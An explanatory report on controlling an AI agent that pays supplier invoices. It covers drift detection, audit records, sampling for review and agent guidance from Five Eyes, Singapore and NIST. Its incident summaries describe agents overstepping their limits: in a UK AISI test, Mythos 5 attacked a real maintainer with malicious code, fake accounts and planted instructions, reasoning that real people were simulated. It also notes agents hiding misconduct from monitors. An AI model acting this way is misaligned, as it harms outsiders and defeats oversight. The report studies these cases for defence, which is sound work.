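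A company can ease the conflict by keeping the agent's working memory separate from its record of decisions. The agent loses each note as soon as the note's purpose ends. For each consequential step, the decision record holds the items the agent relied on, where they came from and who approved them, without personal details that the explanation doesn't need. Few people can open the record, and it has its own deletion date. Storing only a hash of each note would reveal less, but it would make decisions harder to explain, and someone could recover a short note by hashing likely guesses.

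Even with this arrangement, if the company removes a detail that later turns out to matter, it can no longer show exactly what the agent knew. Better rules about what the agent writes to memory reduce how often the company has to decide whether to remove something. The note "Send Harlow Paper's confirmations to Sam Ortiz until 1 June" would have directed the agent just as well, and it includes an expiry date and doesn't mention anyone's health.

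## How can an organisation tell that an agent's behaviour has drifted?

When the company approved its invoice agent in January, the agent almost always compared an invoice with the supplier's message before paying it. By June it was skipping that comparison more often. No rule required the comparison, so the policy engine blocked nothing and the agent kept all its permissions. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly calls this a gap in access control, which establishes an agent's identity and what it may access, but not whether it still behaves as it did when it was granted access.

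Behavioural drift is a change over time in an agent's behaviour from what the organisation approved. To detect it, the organisation needs a baseline, which is a record of how the agent behaved at approval, on known kinds of task and with a known model, prompt and set of tools. Without a baseline, the organisation can find out that its agent skips comparisons, for example, but not whether it has always done so.

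| Cause of drift | Example | What the configuration shows |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The company moves the agent to a newer model | The new name, unless the provider changes the model under the old name |
| Edited prompt or tools | Someone shortens the standing instructions | The edit, but not a change inside a service that a tool calls |
| Accumulated memory | Notes about trouble-free payments make the agent less careful | New notes every day, but not which of them matter |
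| Long session | An instruction drops out during compaction | Nothing |
| Changed environment | Suppliers start sending links instead of attached invoices | Nothing |

An organisation can find most changes to an agent's model, prompt and tools by comparing files, but it has to watch what the agent does to find the effects of memory, long sessions and a changed environment.

### Registering the agent's definition

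The company first puts everything that defines the agent into one record: the model's name and version, the standing instructions, the tools with their descriptions, the settings, and any procedures that a reviewer has accepted. It leaves out ordinary notes because they change daily, and someone would have to approve the agent again every day.

The harness then computes a hash of the record and, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, computes it again before each task. If someone changes "$5,000" to "$50,000" in the instructions, the two hashes no longer match, and the harness can refuse to start the agent until a person approves the new version. The mismatch shows only that the record has changed, so the company should keep the old record to see what is different. It also has to protect the stored hash, since anyone who could replace both the record and the hash could hide an edit. *Behavioral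 Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that the owner cryptographically sign each version of an agent's policies, which makes it much harder to hide an edit this way.

The same method works for individual tools. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) stores a fingerprint of each tool's published interface, along with rules on access and behaviour, and checks calls against them. In a test on 45 artificial cases, the system blocked 29 of the 35 unsafe ones and flagged the other six for review or with a warning. It blocked none of the ten safe cases. The test did not cover real traffic, and Gupta leaves to future work the problem of a service whose behaviour changes while its interface stays the same. For example, a bank's payment service might begin to read amounts in cents instead of dollars without any change to its published interface.

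A hash can also miss a change to the model itself. The company's record identifies the model only by name, so the hash stays the same if the provider updates the model under that name. Choosing a fixed, dated version helps where the provider offers one. A hash also can't show whether the original description was true. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that an agent can declare one capability to other agents and execute another, and presents a tool that looks for such mismatches using artificial tests and records of real runs.

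An organisation should retest a changed agent before approving it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) limits any certificate of reliability to the model versions, mix of tasks and arrangement of agents that produced it. A good record with last year's model therefore doesn't show that the agent is reliable with this year's.

### Measuring what the agent does

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of 12 measures, three of which concern tools. One compares how often the agent uses each tool in different periods. Another compares the inputs it gives the tools. The third counts how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one sequence of tool calls into another.

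A higher value for that count doesn't always mean a more serious change. If the invoice agent skips the inbox, its path differs from the usual one by a single deletion. If it reads the inbox before listing the invoices, which is harmless, the path differs by two edits. The company would learn more by directly counting the payments made without the comparison.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that order can still matter when something interrupts the agent. An agent that stops after paying but before writing its note may pay again the next day. Path length is also easy to record, and a sudden fall may mean the agent has stopped checking something. Denials and escalations are useful because the policy engine already logs them. More denials suggest the agent is attempting more forbidden actions, although a new rule would also increase denials. Fewer escalations could mean that the agent has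 become more reliable or that it has stopped asking.

All these figures depend on the work that arrives, a problem that standard tasks avoid. The company could keep 50 invented invoices in a test copy of its accounts system and have the agent process them every week. It should repeat each invoice several times, because the agent may act differently on the same input. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses repeated trials and passes an agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the required level.

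Some changes, such as less accurate summaries, need a model to judge them, and it should be a different model from the one the agent uses. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of one model worked in sequence, and in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, both did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent made 1% of its payments without the comparison when the company approved it, and the true figure has since doubled to 2%. The number of runs the company needs in each period is roughly

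n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With 0.01 and 0.02, the answer is about 2,300 runs before the change and another 2,300 after it.

| Change in the rate | Runs needed in each period | Time at 100 runs a week |
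|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | About 100 | 1 week |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 | 23 weeks |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | About 235,000 | 45 years |

A company with 100 runs a week would notice a collapse in the agent's behaviour within days, but would need more than five months to confirm that the share of payments made without the comparison had doubled from 1% to 2%. By then the agent would have made about 46 such payments. For rare and serious acts, such as paying an account that nobody has confirmed, a trend would appear too late to help. The company needs a rule that blocks the act, and should investigate every attempt. Testing the agent on standard tasks doesn't solve this either, because 300 runs without an error rule out only error rates above about 1%.

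The 5% also holds only for a single comparison planned in advance. If a company tested 12 independent measures this way, a perfectly stable agent would set off at least one alarm 46% of the time. Checking the results daily adds more chances for error. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that standard certification methods fail when a team watches a dashboard and stops testing once the number looks good. They offer a test that stays valid whenever the team stops, and in their trials it wrongly certified a system at most 4.7% of the time.

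### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have studied long sessions more directly than the other causes of drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The prompt set a goal, such as maximising profit, and emails and news articles then pressed the agent towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. To score drift from 0 (none) to 1, the researchers compared what share of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal under this pressure and without it.

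Over 30 simulated quarters with profit as the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted most. Adding a reminder to the prompt that profit was the only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the agent was instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its original goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agents failed more often by inaction than by action, keeping shares they should have sold. Counts of tool calls can miss this kind of drift, because the agent makes no suspicious call.

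Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause. Agents drifted much less when the researchers filled the session with meaningless text of the same length, so length alone was not the main cause. They suspect that agents increasingly copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models showed essentially no drift under 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading tests. In a second simulation, where the agent decided the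 order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well after a similar takeover.

A company that moves a drifting agent to a better model in the middle of a task should start a fresh session, because the old session record may carry the drift over to the new model. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy. Their violations tended to increase as the session went on, so a short test before approval could miss this.

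These experiments put agents under unusually persistent pressure and gave them a choice between two clear goals. Each lasted one long session, not months of office work, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The experiments show that agents can drift within a session, but not how often an invoice agent would drift.

### Project Vend

A longer record comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's report on that phase says customers talked it into many discounts and some free items. After an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

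On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Anthropic's account of the project doesn't support the O'Reilly essay's description of it as a clear case of drift, with discounts increasing in a simulated shop that nobody was attacking. The shop was real, and its customers immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Anthropic's report gives no figures for discounts over time, so Claudius may have been equally easy to persuade throughout. The identity episode is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but it lasted two days, and a monthly average could easily hide it.

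Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, with newer models, better tools, revised instructions and a second agent as chief executive. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up all the revenue from a sale. A monitor that counted only discounts would have shown a great improvement. Employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius, the first agent, for deals, so some of the change probably came from the customers. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", and a simple count of messages would have revealed the overnight activity.

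### Can a contract keep drift within bounds?

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, goes beyond detection and argues that enforcement can keep drift below a calculable level. A contract lists the conditions for starting a task, the rules the agent must follow and what should happen when it breaks one. The drift score combines the weighted share of rules broken with the change in the agent's mix of actions. With the default weights given in the follow-up paper, it is

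D = 0.6 × share of rules broken + 0.4 × change in the mix of actions

The second term is 0 if the mix matches the baseline and 1 if the two have no actions in common. An agent that breaks 10% of its rules and whose mix changes by 0.05 scores 0.08.

Bhardwaj then assumes that two forces act on the score, along with random variation. The agent drifts away from its contract at a steady rate, α, while enforcement pulls it back at γ times the current drift, D. The forces balance when α = γD, so the average drift settles at α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, average drift settles at 0.2.

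The mathematics is standard and follows from the assumptions. One stated result is that average drift stays below 1 if γ is greater than α, but the score can't exceed 1 anyway. The guarantee is useful only if α/γ is small and there is evidence that enforcement pulls drift back.

Bhardwaj tested the bound on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in simulated financial advice sessions of 12 turns. Average drift ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 and never exceeded 0.264, but it was still rising at the end. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth, so the sessions were too short to show that drift settles. The fitted curves explained between 49% and 75% of the variation. The study can't show that contracts reduced drift, because it reports no drift scores for sessions without a contract, on the grounds that they had no reference to compare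 with.

Another of Bhardwaj's experiments is evidence against the bound. Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract, including the recovery step that is supposed to correct the agent, and average drift did not change. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.084 in all five versions. If enforcement reduced drift, removing it should have increased drift, but Bhardwaj concludes instead that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. By default, the software's recovery step only sends a notification, and the organisation has to write the correction itself. The drift score may still be useful for monitoring, but a company should not rely on the bound to limit what its agent does.

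### Is "drift" one problem?

"Drift" arguably covers failures with little in common. In *Measuring What Persists* (2026), an agent drifts when it loses its distinctive character and voice. Gupta counts a mismatch between a tool and its approved interface as drift, and Arike and colleagues use the word for pursuing the wrong goal. A hash can detect a changed interface but not a wrong goal, and a change of voice may not matter to a company that uses an agent to pay invoices.

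Many alarms would also result from changes in the work. Suppose the invoice agent refers 2% of domestic invoices and 20% of foreign ones to a clerk. If foreign invoices rise from 10% to 30% of all invoices, the overall referral rate almost doubles, from 3.8% to 7.4%, although the agent treats each kind exactly as before. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a baseline can become outdated in this way and cause false alarms.

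The objection is a good reason not to treat a drift score as a diagnosis, but monitoring is still useful. The company can compare similar cases by looking at domestic and foreign invoices separately, and it can use the standard tasks to narrow down the cause. If the agent does worse on them with an empty memory, the likely cause is the model, the prompt or a tool. If the hash is unchanged in that case, the cause is probably the provider or a service behind a tool. If the agent does worse only with a copy of its current memory, the cause is probably the notes, through either ordinary error or poisoning. If it does as well as before in both cases, the company should look at the workload, the environment and long sessions.

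### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm that only adds a line to a dashboard leaves the agent free to continue. The O'Reilly essay recommends a graded response: closer monitoring or human review of risky actions after a small shift, less access after a larger one, and suspension after a severe one. If the invoice agent starts skipping comparisons, the harness could require a clerk to approve every payment while the agent keeps reading invoices and drafting emails. This limits the damage while someone checks whether the alarm was false.

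The harness should also save the agent's definition, memory and recent paths before anyone tries to fix the problem, because editing the prompt or clearing the memory could destroy evidence. A named person then looks for the cause and decides when the agent gets its permissions back.

The system should not respond by relaxing its own limits. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit a threshold that loosens after each violation, and proposes that a broken contract stop the agent and escalate the matter. A baseline that updates itself has a similar weakness even without an attacker. If the company only compared this month with last month, the share of payments made without the comparison could rise from 1% to 5% over a year without any monthly change large enough to raise an alarm. The January baseline should therefore stay in place until a person approves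 a new one.

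## What evidence is reviewed after deployment, and what follows from it?

Whoever approves a new baseline or restores a suspended agent's permissions needs evidence. Most of it comes from records that the harness kept while the agent worked, so the company has to decide what the harness will record before anything goes wrong.

### What a record must hold

Suppose Harlow Paper really has changed banks, and the invoice agent pays invoice 4471 into the new account. A record that lets a reviewer reconstruct the decision months later might look like this:

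```
Record 0187        Friday 6 March 2026
Agent              Invoice agent, definition 14, hash 9c41e7
Model              Fixed version of 12 January 2026
Task               "Pay the Harlow Paper invoice that is due this week."
                   Typed by M. Osei, 10:51
Path               1. List invoices: one due, 4471, $1,840
                   2. Read inbox: message of 10:42 gives new account 7305
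                   3. Change bank details to 7305: M. Osei approved, 11:26
Proposed action    Pay invoice 4471, $1,840, to account 7305
Rule applied       Rule set 7, rule 4: first payment into an account, ask
Approver saw       Full text of the request, stored as shown at 11:31
Approver           J. Lind, own login, chose "Pay once" at 11:34
Basis              Osei phoned the number on file at 11:20, note attached
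Result             Bank accepted the payment at 11:34
```

Without the version numbers, a reviewer in June might judge a March payment by June's rules and could not rerun the task with the same agent. The path shows where the account number came from. Approving a bare command is a very different decision from approving a payment after a warning that nobody has phoned the supplier, but without the stored request, both would be recorded only as "approved".

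The harness should write the record and keep it where the agent can't edit it. An agent that wrote its own record could enter an approval it had only inferred.

### Why a log doesn't prove authorisation

An ordinary activity log of a payment might contain only the result, the time and the agent's account name. Those entries would be the same if a forger had prompted the payment. They show that the agent held a valid credential, but not that anyone with authority approved the action. The agents that deleted Lemkin's database and Yue's email also held valid credentials.

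Even an entry marked "approved" needs checking, because the approval might be a standing one from another task or cover a different amount. A reviewer should be able to match each payment to one approval, given before the money left, for the same supplier, amount and account. The reviewer should start from the bank statement, because a payment the agent made through a script might never appear in the harness's log.

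### Choosing what to read

If the agent makes 400 payments a month and two are wrong, a random sample of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the errors. Random samples are better for estimating the rate of frequent errors, and they can reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

A risk-based sample selects payments of kinds the company already knows are risky, such as first payments into an account, payments just under the limit, and payments approved in less than two seconds. If 12 of the 400 payments go to new accounts, reviewing all 12 is less work than reviewing the random sample, and a typical invoice fraud would be among them.

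Denials and near misses are worth reading in full, at least while there are few of them. A near miss is an error that only luck or the last check stopped, such as a payment that failed because the account had closed. A denial may point to a forged email or to a rule that is too strict. The agent's response to the denial is often more informative, since an agent that tried three other routes to the same account is more worrying than one that stopped and asked.

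Complaints reveal errors that every other check missed, but only if someone notices them and objects. Harlow Paper will report a missing payment, while a supplier that received the same payment twice may keep quiet. OpenAI describes using models to analyse users' reactions to an agent's work, which can expose a failure that the users haven't recognised. This wouldn't help with suppliers who never talk to the agent.

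Evidence from deployment still needs to be reviewed even when a model has been tested beforehand. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review before internal release missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in monitored use.

At the company, someone who neither sets the agent's tasks nor approves its payments could read the samples and denials every week. The head of accounts and a security specialist could then decide each month whether to change any permissions, and meet immediately after a serious incident. The team that built the agent can explain the records but shouldn't make these decisions.

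### Which findings change a permission

| Finding | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Many correct payments of one kind, checked independently | Widens: drops approval for that kind |
| Clerks approve planted false requests | Keeps the limits and repairs the approval step |
| The agent repeatedly proposes payments that nobody requested | Narrows: requires approval for every payment |
| Money reaches an unconfirmed account | Withdraws the payment tool until someone finds the cause |
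| The model or its instructions change | Returns to the original limits and retests |

A rule for widening an agent's permissions might read: "The agent may make payments of $5,000 to $8,000 without approval, to any account the supplier has used for a year, once it has made 300 consecutive payments of that size without an error. All 300 must have been made under one definition of the agent and checked by someone other than the approver. The head of accounts must sign the change, which lapses after six months."

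The matching rule for reversing the change might read: "One wrong payment in this range, or two blocked attempts in a month to pay an account that doesn't qualify, restores the $5,000 limit the same day. The count then starts again from zero." Reducing autonomy needs less evidence than increasing it because a false alarm takes up only some of the clerks' time.

After 300 clean payments, the true error rate could still be about 1%, so whether they are enough depends on what a mistake costs. In an example with invented numbers, a clerk's check costs $3. A wrong payment to a long-standing supplier usually comes back, and might cost $50 in staff time. At an error rate of 1%, that is 50 cents per payment, which is less than the check costs. If the money couldn't be recovered and the average payment in this range were $6,500, the same error rate would cost $65 per payment. The company would then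 need about 6,500 clean payments to show that dropping the check saved money, which would take more than ten years at 12 payments a week. A good record can therefore justify removing approval when the company can reverse mistakes, but seldom otherwise.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to review its own work in this way. In July 2026 it was measuring how well agents could attack computer networks by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Axios reports in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet.

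On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to plant instructions for other people's coding assistants. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

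Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", which left open whether it had made an honest mistake. In August, AISI said it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If a mistake caused the attack, clearer information should have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident:

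1. They took the session up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and shortened it by compaction, as the original test had done.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.
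4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the tool results, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

They ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. The attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared for it in every run. Its answers to the direct questions did change, and after about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

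An explicit prohibition had much more effect than the facts did. When the summary also contained a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Developers would normally put such a limit in the system prompt or the user's request, and the result doesn't show how well a prohibition would work in either place.

Only a replay could separate these explanations. The original transcript contains one course of events and Mythos 5's own account of its target, and a reader could reasonably conclude from it that the model was confused. Järviniemi and colleagues changed what the model knew, reran the same moment, and found that correct information changed its answers but not its actions. An organisation that responded to the incident only by telling its agents more about what was real would therefore have fixed very little.

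Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. It often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as evidence of a simulation, although many human developers keep such a file for their coding assistants. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the surroundings were fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

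A replay of one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so the team built 100 simulated scenarios with the same temptation and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI had already used this test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. An accounts department could do the same on a small scale by turning each fraud attempt into a standard test for the next version of its agent.

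AISI also withdrew permissions and later restored them on stated conditions. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests. None of these changes relies on the model behaving better. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made them by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

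### How OpenAI watches its own agents

AISI found its incident through network traffic, after the agents had acted. OpenAI tries to notice such behaviour among its own agents early enough to intervene. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by human responders. The lowest layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation.

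Layers make it practical to monitor a lot of activity, because a check that uses few resources can cover everything and more intensive checks can be reserved for suspicious cases. But as with Claude Code's two-stage classifier, a later layer that receives only flagged cases can't catch what an earlier layer missed.

OpenAI checks the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it. Recorded incidents test only whether the monitors catch known behaviour, so audits are needed to find what the monitors missed.

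OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to evade the monitors. If a developer trained an agent until monitors stopped flagging it, the agent might learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it.

### Where review falls short

Few organisations can read everything their agents do. After a series of incidents in its own cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three break-ins to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each. The review found no further cases as serious as these four. The fourth incident dated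 from January and came to light in August, which shows how much a clean result depends on searching the right records.

A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by an agent's justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably not have flagged one of these incidents, because the agent's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A reviewer needs facts from outside the agent's account, such as who owns the system the agent entered. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

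In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. AISI's data can't settle this because training and test awareness changed together. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

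This problem affects records of real work less than test results, which is a good reason to give those records more weight. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) accordingly covers monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment as well as fixed tests. But the problem can still arise in real work. OpenAI has reported signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, and an agent that wrongly believes its surroundings are fake may be careless with real people.

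**Anthropic and AISI each reviewed their own work.** Anthropic assessed its own model, and it also produced the comparison of flagged sessions that supports its auto mode. AISI reviewed a test it had designed, and it used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, although Opus 5 was one of the models under test. The two organisations reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5, which lends those conclusions some support, but they had shared findings during their reviews.

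Outside review can correct for some of this if the reviewer gets enough access. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. For the separate incidents in Anthropic's own tests, Anthropic agreed, initially for eight weeks, to give METR transcripts from beyond the period under review and to let employees share confidential information. Publication also helps. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will disclose such behaviour. It came with six reports covering the previous six months, though OpenAI still chooses what to include.

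**Privacy.** The records reviewed also contain bank details and other people's letters. In the AISI investigation, a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted ones. The company could show its weekly reviewer only the last four digits of each account, and open the full record after an incident. Redaction makes some errors harder to find. For example, a reviewer can't tell that an email is forged without seeing the sender's address.

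**Harm already done.** A review can help prevent further wrong payments, but consequential steps still need a gate beforehand because a review can't reverse a payment already made. Stopping the agent may not end the damage. In AISI's replays, models that gave up the attack typically didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer. When the company withdraws the invoice agent's payment tool, someone also has to cancel the payments the agent scheduled, restore the bank details it changed, and warn anyone who received its emails.

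## What do laws and standards ask for, and what do organisations do?

A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers must follow ordinary law on bookkeeping, contracts and data protection, but it can largely choose how to control the agent. The main official texts written for agents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to certain uses of AI, and paying invoices isn't one of them.

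### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For single actions, the agencies recommend that a central policy engine verify the agent's identity and authorisation at every request. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer justified.

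One of their scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

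The agencies also warn that agents may chain actions in ways nobody anticipated. They recommend defining the permitted flow of control in advance and separating the roles of planning, reading and acting. They don't describe rules that make one action depend on another, such as blocking payments to a supplier until someone has confirmed its new bank details. Separate roles can't replace such a rule, because a reading agent could take an account number from a forged email and pass it to an acting agent while both stay within their roles.

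They advise operators to monitor how agents use memory, but give no advice on who may write to it, how long items should last or how to remove a bad one.

The agencies are much more specific about approval. Under their guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps need a person's agreement. They should sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the agent may not take a high-impact action without prior approval. A person must approve any request to delete logs. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they all run on the same model, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model usually failed on the same tasks. The agencies recommend testing whether agents can get around human approval,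 but they don't recommend testing whether the people approving actions catch mistakes.

They recommend that people review logs afterwards with the help of automated analysis, giving priority to cases where a guardrail blocked an action or a person refused it. They also recommend comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline, and reducing its autonomy after failures.

The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, although the guidance also gives advice on credentials and approvals for high-impact actions. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a more gradual approach, in which organisations start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and later expand the agent's autonomy and privileges. The company could follow this approach by having the agent match invoices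 to suppliers' messages for a few months while a clerk makes the payments.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Following the framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

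IMDA prefers limits that work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block the call instead of telling the agent not to make it. If the agent has to follow a set procedure, the organisation should build the order of steps into the workflow. People also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. At the invoice company, a clerk who may approve payments only up to $5,000 couldn't authorise the agent to pay $8,000.

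IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require approval. If the company required approval for every payment, its clerks would receive hundreds of requests a month. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval only above a set amount.

Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, IMDA recommends checking how well people review an agent's proposals. It says organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change proposals, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without looking at them.

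That measure is hard to interpret when bad requests are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the agent makes 400 a month, a perfect reviewer would have nothing to refuse in about two months out of three. Someone who approved everything would have the same record in those months. The company can learn a little more from response times, since nobody can check a new bank account in two seconds. It could directly measure the share of bad requests that reviewers catch by planting false ones.

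IMDA also wants changes to a model, its tools or its surroundings to trigger a review, with more or less depth depending on the risk. It says minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may need only light review. But adding one character to a prompt can change "$5,000" to "$50,000", which is a major change if a control depends on that prompt. A company would do better to classify a change by what it newly permits.

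IMDA notes that an agent with persistent memory can carry sensitive data from one session to another, and recommends limiting the memory that agents share. It also names memory poisoning as a common threat. It says much less about who should approve what an agent learns.

### NIST and OWASP

NIST has not yet finished a standard for agent permissions. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the agency started a programme in February on agent security, identity and how agents operate together. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also arranged listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors. As part of this work, NIST asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are unpredictable. Two of the people who asked that question have since written about agent identity. Fisher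 (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses how to design systems that manage agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST is also preparing versions of its general security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and their mitigations, which is open for comment until 18 December. These newer documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST used to write AI.

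The most concrete text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and notes that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The practices include collecting and keeping evidence, securing the monitors, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

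The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Serious overreach fits this definition, but the invoice fraud doesn't, because "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker, who in this case used a forged email. A company that used the definition to decide what to record would need a separate category for prompt injection.

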